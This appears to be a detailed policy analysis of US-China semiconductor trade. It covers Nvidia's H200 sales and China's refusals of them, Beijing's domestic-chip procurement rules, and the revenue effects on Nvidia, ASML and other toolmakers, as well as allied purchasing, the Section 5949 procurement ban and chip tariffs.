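Huang had returned as chief executive by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate committee, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He said the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. In his written statement, he did not ask for permission to sell to China or mention resuming H200 shipments.

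Liu reported in August, in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, that by the end of the year Nvidia would also begin shipping small quantities of a chip tailored for Chinese customers. In November, Kress did not say whether Nvidia would pursue other business in China. Several bills to tighten export controls had gained support in Congress, so Nvidia might not be able to resume H200 sales even if Beijing allowed the imports.

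### How much of the Chinese market Nvidia has left

According to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, Huang has said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from near monopoly to effectively nothing. That share was probably too low for the autumn of 2026. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about as much raw computing power, so the 89,000 H200s sold under licence in Nvidia's third quarter can be counted as about 89,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 works out at 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. On these rough figures, Nvidia's licensed sales that quarter provided about 40 per cent as much computing power as Huawei's output, before the halt ended those sales.

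Sales figures also exclude most of the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers use. El Espectador's *Restricciones de EE.UU. a chips de IA presentan un dilema a Xi* reports that, before the remote-access rule, the Institute for Progress projected that smuggled chips would supply 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and chips rented abroad a third.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Developers who rent or smuggle Nvidia's chips have reason to keep writing software for CUDA, so some of the dependence that Huang wants to preserve has outlasted Nvidia's official sales.

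Chinese companies still order what Nvidia can legally sell. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each. The card is meant for powerful desktop computers, but the companies wanted it mainly for inference. Total Chinese orders exceeded six million, but Nvidia indicated that it could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027. It told partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of their orders.

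These orders support the first premise for companies, but officials wanted inference to run on Chinese chips. In 2025 they had discouraged purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, which performs similarly to the new cards, so Beijing could block these too.

### China's rules for its own buyers

Import licences determine which chips enter China. Beijing also influences what particular buyers choose, sometimes through general standards, such as those for energy efficiency, and more directly through three purchasing rules.

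The strictest of them covers data centres that receive state money. People familiar with the order told reporters in November 2025 that regulators had banned foreign AI chips from new state-funded projects. If a data centre was less than 30 per cent complete, its operator had to remove any foreign chips installed or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The order does not apply to a data centre that Alibaba builds without state money.

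For Huawei and smaller designers such as Cambricon, the order creates customers who cannot choose Nvidia even if its chip is cheaper and faster. It also covers AMD and Intel, so a project cannot replace one American supplier with another. But it does not give Chinese chipmakers more memory or factory capacity, so a state-funded project may have to wait for its chips or take some that a private company would otherwise have bought.

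The government's approved-supplier list affects a wider group of buyers. Government departments, public institutions and state-owned companies use it to choose computers and software, and in late 2025 the industry ministry reportedly added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon. The list recommends Chinese products, whereas the data-centre order forbids foreign ones. Listing gives a supplier access to regular state orders and reassures cautious purchasing managers that they will not get into trouble for choosing its chips. Private developers do not have to follow the list, so it has less influence over the companies that train China's most advanced models.

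The third rule covers chipmaking equipment. By the end of 2025, officials were telling chipmakers that at least half of the equipment in a new or expanded factory had to be Chinese. Beijing had not published the requirement, but companies seeking approval to build had to show through their purchasing tenders that they would comply. The rule applies to private as well as state-owned chipmakers, because they all need approval.

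Besides revenue, the requirement gives Chinese toolmakers such as Naura a chance to run new machines in working factories. They need this to find out where the machines fail, but chipmakers are reluctant to risk production on an unproven tool when a proven foreign one is available. The requirement makes chipmakers share that risk. Officials relaxed the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese companies did not yet make everything those lines needed.

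The exception resembles how Beijing treats the H200. It admits some foreign chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tries to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. In both markets it has been strictest where a Chinese product is good enough to use, as one would expect if the stopgap account is right.

### What the refusals cost Chinese developers

Companies in China want H200s and are not the ones refusing them. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA. That is more than $110,000 per chip, though the price includes the rest of the server. A company with an approved H200 in Hong Kong would have paid Nvidia about $27,000 for it.

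The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire estimated 2026 production. Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were short of computing power throughout this period. Beijing was therefore making its AI companies give up a large amount of capacity to reserve a market for its chip companies.

Huawei gains little from China's refusal to buy Nvidia's chips until it can make more of its own. But developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have to adapt their software to Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes them easier for Huawei to keep as customers. The refusal hurts Chinese AI developers now, and will benefit them only if domestic chips become good enough.

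### Protection, bargaining or security

Three motives could explain why Beijing accepts this cost. The first is infant-industry protection, or shielding a new industry from foreign competition until it has enough experience to compete unaided. This motive fits the preference for Chinese chips in inference, the proposal to tie imports to domestic purchases, and the equipment rule, which exempts advanced lines.

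Beijing might instead be holding back purchases to get a better offer from Washington, such as Blackwell chips or looser controls on equipment. The evidence for this is weaker. China's commitments in the October 2025 truce concerned its mineral exports, and no one has reported an offer to admit the H200s in return for a particular concession, though Beijing could have been bargaining in private. Refusing the H200s would also have put little pressure on Nvidia, which had other customers waiting for its newer chips.

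One security concern for Beijing may be that the United States could use the chips to spy on China or disable its systems. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in. The software is optional, but the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on advanced AI chips, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Such a law would make Beijing's concern more reasonable.

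Fear of tampering explains the ban in state-funded data centres better than it explains the limits on private companies. If Beijing believed that H200s were dangerous, it would be odd to let ByteDance train its most important models on them. Beijing also objected when Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, where American officials can reach the hardware more easily than in China. According to Global Times, the commerce ministry called the restriction arbitrary interference in normal trade with other countries. A security complaint can also be a convenient way to keep out a product that domestic or friendlier suppliers can replace, as with the exclusion of Micron in 2023.

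Beijing may also fear losing its supply, with good reason, since Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025. This fear leads to much the same policy as infant-industry protection, because the remedy is to build a domestic industry. The policies would differ only once Huawei could match Nvidia on price and performance without help. A government that only wanted to protect an infant industry could then open the market, while one that feared another ban would keep foreign chips out or limit their share.

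Future events could separate the motives more clearly:

| Event | If the motive is protection | If it is bargaining | If it is fear of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese memory output rises sharply | Beijing cuts import quotas | Little change | Little change |
| Washington offers a concession on newer chips or equipment | Little lasting change | Beijing soon admits more chips | Little change |
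| Chinese experts inspect a chip and find it safe | Little change | Little change | Beijing admits more chips |
| Congress requires location checks | Little change | Beijing may demand something in return | Beijing admits fewer chips |
| A non-American company offers a comparable chip | Beijing limits it too | Beijing may admit it to put pressure on Washington | Beijing admits it if it trusts the maker |

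The evidence so far best fits the view that China is protecting its own chipmakers, probably because it fears another American ban. The main reason for doubt is that much of this evidence comes from unnamed people describing unpublished instructions. Chinese agencies may also disagree about why to refuse the chips. A planning official who wants orders for Huawei and a security official who distrusts Nvidia could support the same customs block.

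Beijing's control over how many of the permitted chips to let in weakens the dependence argument. It can take enough H200s to relieve its developers' worst shortages and leave the remaining demand to Huawei. Such sales add to China's computing power but create little of the dependence meant to justify them. Beijing has taken far fewer chips than Washington offered, so its policy has also denied Chinese developers computing power that American officials were ready to let them have.

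Selling could still give the United States leverage if China came to rely on a large, continuing supply of American chips. For that to happen, Chinese AI companies would have to persuade their government that falling behind in AI is more dangerous than depending on Nvidia. A severe shortage could help them make that case, particularly if the remote-access rule cuts off the chips they rent abroad. But even if the government gave in, it would probably stockpile chips and keep funding domestic alternatives.

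## What the loss of Chinese customers costs sellers and allied governments

When Beijing blocks a shipment of H200s, Nvidia loses the same sale it would have lost if Washington had refused the licence. Opponents of strict export controls argue that such losses eventually harm American security as well as profits, because chip companies fund research from sales revenue.

### How lost sales could weaken research

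A chip company spends much of its money on a new product before it sells the first one. If a design costs $2 billion and the company sells a million chips, each chip has to earn $2,000 above its manufacturing cost to pay for the design. If sales fall by a fifth, each of the 800,000 chips has to earn $2,500. The company can raise its prices, accept a smaller profit or spend less on its next design. Spending less makes it easier for rivals to catch up, in which case the controls will have damaged the lead they were meant to protect. A foreign company that takes the lost orders also has more money for its own research.

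Long (2025) estimated the size of these effects in *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies. In 2024, the baseline year, American companies sold $318 billion of chips worldwide. About $77 billion of that came from China, where they supplied half of all chips bought. The report calculates the effects of losing 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of this Chinese revenue. The smallest loss represents controls on named Chinese companies, and the largest represents a complete end to American chip sales in China.

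| Share of Chinese revenue lost | Revenue lost in the first year | US chip research spending (2024: $56.2 billion) | US chip industry jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.7 billion | $54.9 billion | Over 8,000 |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $52.9 billion | About 20,000 |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | $49.5 billion | Over 40,000 |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | $42.7 billion | Over 80,000 |

Long calculates the research figures by assuming that American chip companies would keep spending 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research, as they did in 2024. A 24 per cent fall in revenue would therefore cut research spending by 24 per cent, or about $14 billion. Long considers the assumption cautious because companies usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when their sales fall.

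Five years after a complete break with China, American companies would spend $57 billion a year on research instead of $72 billion. The lower figure is about what they spent in 2024, so their research spending would not have grown in five years. Chinese chipmakers would earn $62 billion a year instead of $52 billion.

These effects are large, but they depend heavily on the assumptions. A complete break is hypothetical, and the actual controls cover a much narrower range of chips and customers. Long also assumes that American companies would find no other buyers for the chips they could not sell in China. Other buyers would reduce the lost revenue and the pressure to cut research.

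Other assumptions mainly affect who gains. Long assumes that the United States would not use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so foreign companies could take over the lost sales in proportion to their existing market shares. South Korean companies would gain the most, $21 billion, and Chinese companies only $9 billion. Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers would probably increase the Chinese share and make a break more harmful to the American lead. The South Korean figure is probably too high, because Long assumes that American companies supply half of China's memory chips, although they have only a quarter of the world memory market.

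Evidence from companies that lost Chinese customers gives the revenue argument some support. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The report found no evidence that supply chains moved to the United States or to friendly countries in response. The suppliers lost $130 billion in stock-market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

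The New York Fed study is more independent than ITIF's, and it measures what happened instead of assuming it. But it covers suppliers in many industries, and most of the controls it examines came before the AI boom, when few suppliers had other buyers waiting. A fall in share prices also reflects investors' expectations, which may differ from what companies later spend on research.

### When another customer takes the chip

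Nvidia kept growing after it lost a large amount of business in China. China provided $17 billion, or 13 per cent, of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Today Headline's *Nvidia stock dives as chipmaker sees $5.5 billion hit*. When the United States stopped H20 sales that April, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies predicted that Nvidia would lose $10 billion in sales over the following quarters. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier and equivalent to roughly $17 billion every two weeks.

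Licensed sales to China contributed very little to this growth. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, they brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). In the following quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 per cent, in the quarter ending in January 2027, without any data-centre computing sales in China. The $3.9 billion margin of error is larger than the previous quarter's sales to China.

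Growth elsewhere does not by itself show that Nvidia replaced its Chinese sales, since it might have been able to supply China as well. But chips appear to have been scarce in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion that year, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. Much of that pays for buildings and power equipment, but the increase alone is more than 18 times what Nvidia sold in China in its 2025 financial year. Nvidia has also been reserving supplies far ahead. Its commitments to suppliers grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and the latest increase came mainly from memory contracts lasting several years.

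H200s and Nvidia's newer chips both need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. When these inputs are scarce, making H200s for Alibaba can mean making fewer chips for Microsoft. BIS's H200 rules address this conflict by including a protection for American customers. In a shortage, the United States is therefore partly choosing who gets the computing power, and Nvidia's revenue may be much the same either way.

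Timing also affects the cost, because a chip already made for one market is harder to redirect than reserved factory capacity. Nvidia took its $4.5 billion charge on the H20 because customers outside China had better chips to choose from. The H200 is easier to sell elsewhere, and in the first half of its 2027 financial year Nvidia took a charge of only $0.4 billion for unsold H200 stock and related purchase commitments. That charge was smaller partly because the US government was still permitting sales, but the comparison suggests that a company can protect itself by offering China a product it also sells elsewhere.

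Nvidia's accounts also weaken the argument that losing Chinese sales reduces research. Its quarterly operating expenses, which include research, rose from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion in a year, although it sold almost no data-centre chips in China. In the later quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses. A company with that much spare cash can pay for research without Chinese customers. The argument applies better to companies with thinner margins, which might have to choose between research and paying their debts.

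### What the remote-access rule puts at risk

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power threatens far more of Nvidia's revenue than the end of H200 sales did. A data centre in Malaysia that buys Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance counts as a customer outside China, so Nvidia's figures for licensed sales exclude it. *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* reports that the UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri thinks export controls put up to 10 per cent of Nvidia's revenue at risk. Ten per cent of the $130 billion forecast for quarterly revenue would be $13 billion, or $52 billion a year.

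Nvidia would lose that much only if every affected data centre cancelled its orders and no other customer wanted the chips. A server built for Malaysia would also work in a Texas data centre with enough space and electricity. Nvidia's customers outside the largest cloud companies, including smaller AI clouds and industrial firms, spent $47.5 billion on its data-centre products in the October quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Some of them could probably buy the chips that a Malaysian data centre gave up. Nvidia's loss would be larger if power shortages kept these customers from installing more chips.

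American companies could also keep some of the revenue by renting computing power to Chinese developers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares this approach with strict enforcement. In the first scenario, President Trump channels Chinese remote access through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the government enforces the limits on rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. For each scenario, the table shows the ratio of computing power that would be installed in the United States to that available to Chinese companies in 2030.

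| Policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through American clouds | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chip production grows slowly, renting chips to Chinese customers earns American companies income but makes the US lead much smaller. Strict enforcement adds less if Chinese production grows quickly, because China then comes much closer whatever the United States does. The case for giving up the revenue is therefore strongest if supporters of the controls are right that China has difficulty making its own chips.

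Rhodium Group considers a compromise between the two approaches most likely, partly because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation. Sellers' business in China could then become unpredictable. They might lose orders even though the United States would not gain the full lead that strict enforcement could bring.

### Why equipment makers depend more on China

Companies that sell chipmaking machines have much more to lose in China than Nvidia does. In 2024, five of the largest (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) earned nearly 39 per cent of their combined revenue there, according to a congressional report summarised by GuruFocus. The annual accounts of four of them show how much each depended on China. Financial years end in March for Tokyo Electron, June for Lam Research, October for Applied Materials and December for ASML.

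| Company | China's share of revenue, financial year 2024 | Financial year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | About 44% | Just over 40% |
| Lam Research | 42% | 34% |
| Applied Materials | 37% | 30% |
| ASML | 36% | 33% |

The five toolmakers sold 66 per cent more to China in 2024 than in 2022, the year the main US controls began. The equipment controls covered only some machines and factories, and Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in case more restrictions followed. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among the toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024. A complete ban would affect the toolmakers' revenue very differently.

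Toolmakers would struggle to replace China because they have few potential customers. Many kinds of companies can use AI accelerators, but only chip manufacturers need lithography machines, and they buy them only when they build or upgrade a factory. According to SEMI, spending on equipment outside China grew by about $18 billion in 2025. At that pace, it would take nearly three years for other customers to replace China's $49 billion in spending.

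The AI boom may have shortened that period. At the rate SEMI recorded in the third quarter of 2026, annual worldwide equipment sales would be about $195 billion, some $60 billion more than in 2025. If nearly all of that increase came from outside China, other customers would already have added about as much demand as China provided in 2025. But new orders from TSMC would fully replace Chinese ones only if toolmakers could not fill both. Otherwise, losing China would still cost toolmakers tens of billions of dollars a year.

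China's requirement that chipmakers buy at least half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers is also reducing foreign toolmakers' expected earnings there. In January 2026, ASML expected China to provide only about 20 per cent of its sales that year. A threat to stop buying carries less weight with a seller that already expects to lose much of the business. Beijing's leverage as a buyer of equipment is therefore greatest now and weakens as Naura and other Chinese toolmakers improve.

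### How Chinese sales shape allied policy

Dutch restrictions are tightest on the machines that ASML could most easily sell elsewhere. When the Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China in 2019, TSMC, Samsung and Intel all wanted them. The government has been more lenient with older immersion machines, for which China is the main export market. Security can explain some of the difference, since EUV matters most for the most advanced chips. But the pattern also fits a government trying to limit the damage to its most important technology company.

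The same concern helps explain why the Netherlands opposes the MATCH Act, which could stop ASML from selling immersion machines to China and servicing those already there. ASML earns money from repairs and upgrades for years after it sells a machine, so a ban on both would cost it income from machines already in China as well as new sales. The Dutch government would bear part of the cost of an American decision, whereas a ban that applied only to American companies might bring ASML more Chinese orders.

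Japan has more companies at risk. Tokyo Electron had the highest Chinese share of the four, and other Japanese companies supply materials, components and specialised machines. China can also retaliate against industries outside the chip sector. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted equipment sales and servicing. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared Beijing might cut off minerals needed to make cars. The Japanese government could therefore lose the support of a much larger industry if it tightened the rules on Tokyo Electron's exports.

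According to GuruFocus, gaps between national rules let foreign companies keep selling high-end machines to Chinese customers that American toolmakers could not supply. American toolmakers that must give up Chinese sales have a good reason to want companies in allied countries to do the same, even if they would prefer no controls at all.

These interests make a joint policy difficult. The United States could offer Dutch and Japanese companies larger orders from American chip factories, but North American spending on chipmaking equipment fell by a fifth in 2025. New orders came mainly from Taiwan and South Korea, where Washington does not control what chipmakers buy.

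### Micron and the problem of backfilling

Backfilling helps China when it wants to punish one country's supplier but keep buying the same product from another country. Beijing had this option when it excluded Micron in May 2023, because Chinese buyers could switch to Samsung or SK Hynix.

Washington tried to close off that option before the ban. The Financial Times reported in April 2023 that the White House had asked the South Korean government to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to increase their sales to China if Beijing excluded Micron. The request was meant to make excluding Micron more damaging to China. If the Korean companies had refused extra orders, Chinese buyers would have had to pay more, use less memory or turn to less advanced Chinese suppliers.

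The United States had some leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix because the two Korean companies needed American permission to bring controlled equipment into their large memory factories in China. After China announced its ban on Micron, Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, called on the Commerce Department to make sure that companies with such permission did not take Micron's place.

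But the Korean companies had strong reasons to accept the orders. Memory was in surplus in 2023, prices had collapsed, and both companies were cutting production. Refusing would have meant giving up revenue to help an American competitor. Seoul said the companies would make their own decisions. Even if it had agreed to the American request, it would have struggled to check compliance, because a Chinese server maker that buys more from Samsung might be replacing Micron or might be making more servers.

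Micron estimated in June 2023 that about half of its revenue from customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong was at risk, or more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue. By late 2025 it intended to stop supplying server chips to China, according to Long. The exclusion had a lasting effect on Micron's Chinese business, but the company's total revenue still rose from $15.5 billion in its 2023 financial year to $37.4 billion in 2025, as memory prices recovered and AI servers created new demand.

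China would find it harder to exclude Micron from another part of its market during a memory shortage. Samsung and SK Hynix had spare capacity in 2023, but by 2026 Nvidia was signing contracts for years of memory supply. Under those conditions, Micron could sell to other customers, and Chinese buyers would have to compete for Korean chips. The memory market usually swings between shortage and surplus, so China has the most power over Micron when prices are low.

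Long's model estimates that if American companies lost all their memory sales in China, South Korean companies would take $16.1 billion of the $20.1 billion lost, and Chinese companies only $0.8 billion. Both estimates are uncertain, partly because the model uses existing market shares and Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly. But they show why South Korea would give up more than an ally with no memory industry if it agreed to an American request for solidarity. They also show why China might prefer excluding only American suppliers to excluding all foreign ones, which would leave it short of memory.

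Backfilling is a much smaller problem for accelerators. No company outside the United States and China sells a comparable accelerator in large numbers, so Huawei is the main supplier that could replace Nvidia, and it already has more orders than it can fill.

### If AI investment falls

In late 2026, China's bargaining power as a buyer was strongest over equipment makers, weaker over memory makers and very weak over Nvidia. A fall in AI investment would increase it in all three markets, because sellers would have fewer other customers.

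The change could be abrupt for Nvidia. Its largest cloud customers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products in the October quarter. If they cut their orders by 25%, Nvidia would lose about $15 billion a quarter, more than six times its licensed sales to China in the October quarter. It would also still owe money for chips and memory it had agreed to buy. Tom's Hardware reports that $203 billion of its supply commitments fall in the financial year that begins in early 2027. Nvidia might be able to delay or renegotiate some contracts, but it could not cancel all of them without paying.

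If American demand fell sharply, Chinese customers would look much more valuable to Nvidia. The H200 orders they reportedly placed in late 2025 were worth about a tenth of what Nvidia would earn in a year at its latest forecast rate. These orders could not make up for the fall, but they might be Nvidia's largest group of unfilled orders. Beijing could demand lower prices or require buyers to buy a Chinese chip with each Nvidia purchase, and Nvidia would have more reason to accept those terms and to lobby Washington for licences.

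A slump in demand would also strengthen the argument that losing Chinese customers reduces research spending. While other customers are waiting for chips, Nvidia can easily replace a Chinese order and pay for its research. In a slump, refusing an order would reduce its revenue, and smaller chip companies might have to cut research before Nvidia did. American cloud companies would also buy fewer chips, so the computing lead that the controls protect would grow more slowly.

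Chinese orders have already supported equipment makers through one downturn. In 2023, according to SEMI, spending on chipmaking machines fell by more than a quarter in Taiwan but rose by 29 per cent in China, to $36.6 billion. Worldwide spending fell by only 1.3 per cent. If TSMC and the Korean memory makers postponed new factories after an AI slump, Chinese orders could again support equipment makers, unless Chinese companies could by then make most of the machines themselves.

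New controls therefore cost the least money when governments impose them during a boom, but governments have to be willing to keep them when sales fall. A Dutch minister who agrees to limit ASML's Chinese sales while its other customers are expanding could face demands two years later to reverse the decision. Chinese officials can wait for that moment, particularly if state funding lets their chipmakers keep buying when private companies elsewhere stop.

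## Allied procurement: buying together and refusing to buy

Governments can commit to buying from a trusted supplier, which makes it safer for the supplier to invest. Such commitments would also make it easier for a Dutch minister to keep ASML out of the Chinese market during a slump, because the company would still have those orders. Governments can also refuse to buy from a Chinese supplier. This reduces the Chinese supplier's sales, but it helps a trusted supplier only if the governments buy from one instead.

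### How a guaranteed order lowers costs

A chip factory needs billions of dollars before it sells anything, and lenders want to know who will buy its output. In a purchase guarantee, a government promises to buy a stated quantity at a stated price, or to pay the difference if the market price falls below a floor. In July 2025, for example, the US Defense Department guaranteed the rare-earths producer MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for two magnet metals over ten years. If the market pays $70, the government adds $40. A price floor costs the government nothing while the market price is above it. With a floor, unlike a building grant, the government pays only for what the factory produces.

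Guaranteed orders also speed up the fall in cost that comes with experience, known as the learning curve. If the first unit costs c₁ and Q is the total number made so far, the cost of the next unit is roughly:

c = c₁ × Q^(−b)

Economists found that the cost of memory chips falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, which makes b about 0.322. At that rate, a chip that costs $10 after the first million would cost $8 after two million, $6.40 after four million and $5.12 after eight million. The first $2 of savings takes one million extra chips, while the last $1.28 takes four million. An order of a given size therefore lowers the cost of a new product much more than that of one factories have made for decades.

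Bown notes that, in the same study of memory chips, some of the learning reached companies in other countries. An American guarantee could therefore help Samsung as well as Micron. That suits an alliance, but some of the knowledge might also reach China.

Trusted buyers' orders can help deny China chipmaking equipment, but only while machines are scarce. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), Pottinger suggested that the Netherlands could impose a "soft ban" by giving factories outside China priority on ASML's waiting list.

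### The government as first customer in the 1960s

The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, is the classic case of a government creating a market for chips. Military and space programmes bought about half of all American semiconductors in the early 1960s, but most of those were single transistors. The programmes bought a much larger share of the new integrated circuits, according to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971.

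| Year | US production of integrated circuits | Average price | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

NASA's Apollo programme and the Air Force's Minuteman II missile programme placed many of the early orders. Apollo's guidance computer used Fairchild's circuits, and Minuteman II used circuits from Texas Instruments. Both programmes needed small, light and reliable electronics, so they could justify a price that no radio maker would have paid.

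The average price fell by 95 per cent in six years. Dividing the value of each year's production by the average price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. The price fell by about 23 per cent for each doubling of cumulative output, close to the rate economists later found for memory chips. Price is an imperfect guide to cost, since competition also reduced profit margins, and the circuits of 1968 were more complex than those of 1962.

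Government purchases grew from $4 million to about $115 million, while their share of the market shrank. Private computer makers started buying once the price had fallen far enough. The government did not have to support the industry indefinitely, because its orders had made the product attractive to other buyers.

This precedent fits today's mature-node chips poorly. In 1962 the integrated circuit was at the start of its learning curve, and no foreign company sold a cheaper one. The 28-nanometre process is more than a decade old, and Chinese factories already make chips with it in huge numbers. Governments also buy a much smaller share of the world's chips now, only about 1 per cent directly, though the figure would be higher if it included chips inside other products.

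*Taking on the World's Factory*, a memo the Federation of American Scientists published after a public call for ideas, proposes that the US government create a chip reserve modelled on the country's oil reserve. The Commerce Department would sign recurring contracts with American and partner factories, buy their spare output when demand was weak, and sell chips during shortages. This would give new factories a steady customer. But stored oil stays useful for decades and suits many buyers, whereas a car maker needs particular chips, and the reserve might not hold them.

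### Section 5949 and the problem of hidden chips

Refusing to buy costs much less than a guarantee, but the buyer has to know what is inside the products it buys. Section 5949 of the US defence authorisation act for 2023 will test whether the federal government can find out. From 23 December 2027, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips from the Chinese contract manufacturer SMIC, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or their affiliates. According to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*, the defence and commerce secretaries can add other companies connected to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

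The ban is broader for critical systems. For example, an agency could not buy a ground station that controls a drone containing a SMIC chip, even if the station itself had none. The ban applies to even the smallest purchases and to ordinary goods sold in shops. But agencies can keep equipment they already own and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt for another year, until 23 December 2028.

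The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed rule from the agencies that write federal purchasing regulations, sets out how companies would trace the chips. Before bidding, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its products by checking government lists and manufacturers' websites. If those were inconclusive, it would have to ask its suppliers. It would then certify what it found and require its subcontractors to do the same. A company that later discovered or suspected a banned chip would have to report it within 72 hours.

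The system relies mostly on companies' statements. A contractor could accept certifications listed by the Commerce Department unless it had reason to doubt them. Contractors that report chips in products somebody else made are protected from civil liability, which gives them less reason to hide a problem. But a laptop maker may buy a power controller from a distributor that does not know which factory made the silicon inside. If the distributor gives a mistaken answer in good faith, the error passes up the supply chain.

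The ban is also narrower than its sponsors first wanted. Mondaq's *Section 5949* recounts that senators Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn proposed adding the three chipmakers to Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, an earlier procurement ban on Huawei and other Chinese telecom companies. Section 889 also stops agencies from hiring contractors that use the banned equipment in their own operations. Congress instead let contractors keep using Chinese chips in work unrelated to the government, and gave them five years to prepare. The law required a final rule by 23 December 2025, as Mondaq's *'(Don't) Let The Chips Fall Where They May'* (2024) notes, but the FAR Council did not publish even a proposal until February 2026, leaving contractors less time to learn the details.

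### Tariffs that miss most Chinese chips

A procurement ban affects only companies that sell to the government, while tariffs can influence every importer. The United States has several tariffs on chips, imposed under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices, and Section 232, which allows tariffs for national security. The table lists the rates in early December 2026.

| Tariff | Rate | Status |
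|---|---|---|
| Section 301, on forced technology transfer | 50% on Chinese chips | In force |
| Section 301, on China's chip industry | 0% | A higher rate, not yet set, begins on 23 June 2027 |
| Section 301, on excess manufacturing capacity | Up to 10% on technology imports from China | Proposed on 25 November 2026 |
| Section 232, on national security | 25% on some advanced logic chips from any country | In force since January 2026 |

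The proposed tariff would come on top of the existing 50 per cent, so a chip shipped directly from China could face up to 60 per cent. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) reports that the Trade Representative is also considering a rate of up to 40 per cent, including any existing forced-labour tariff, on all Chinese goods if talks with China fail. The government will take comments until 5 January 2027, and Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* gives 11 March as the deadline for a decision.

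High tariffs on Chinese chips have little effect because the United States imports few of them directly from China. Most arrive inside other products or after packaging in a third country. Kilcrease and Gertz (2026), in *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations*, therefore want to tax the Chinese chips inside imported goods, either by value or at a fixed amount per chip. In the FAS memo's example, a car maker in Indonesia puts $3,000 of Chinese silicon into a $35,000 car, and a 50 per cent tariff on that silicon adds $1,500 to the cost of importing the car.

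Customs officers cannot see who made a chip inside a car. FAS proposes a database in which importers would register every Chinese chip in their products, backed by random inspections in which officials take products apart. For cheap chips, the paperwork could cost more than the tariff. A 50 per cent tariff on a 40-cent chip is 20 cents, and a car can contain a thousand or more chips from dozens of suppliers. Kilcrease and Gertz, fellows at the think tank CNAS, suggest that the tracing rules for Section 5949 could serve as a model, so those rules may matter more than the purchases they govern.

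Even a tariff that applied to every hidden chip would move some Chinese sales to other countries instead of ending them. China's trade surplus with the world reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025, while the American deficit with China was the smallest in about two decades. American factories might still lose their European customers to Chinese competitors, even if the tariff protected them at home.

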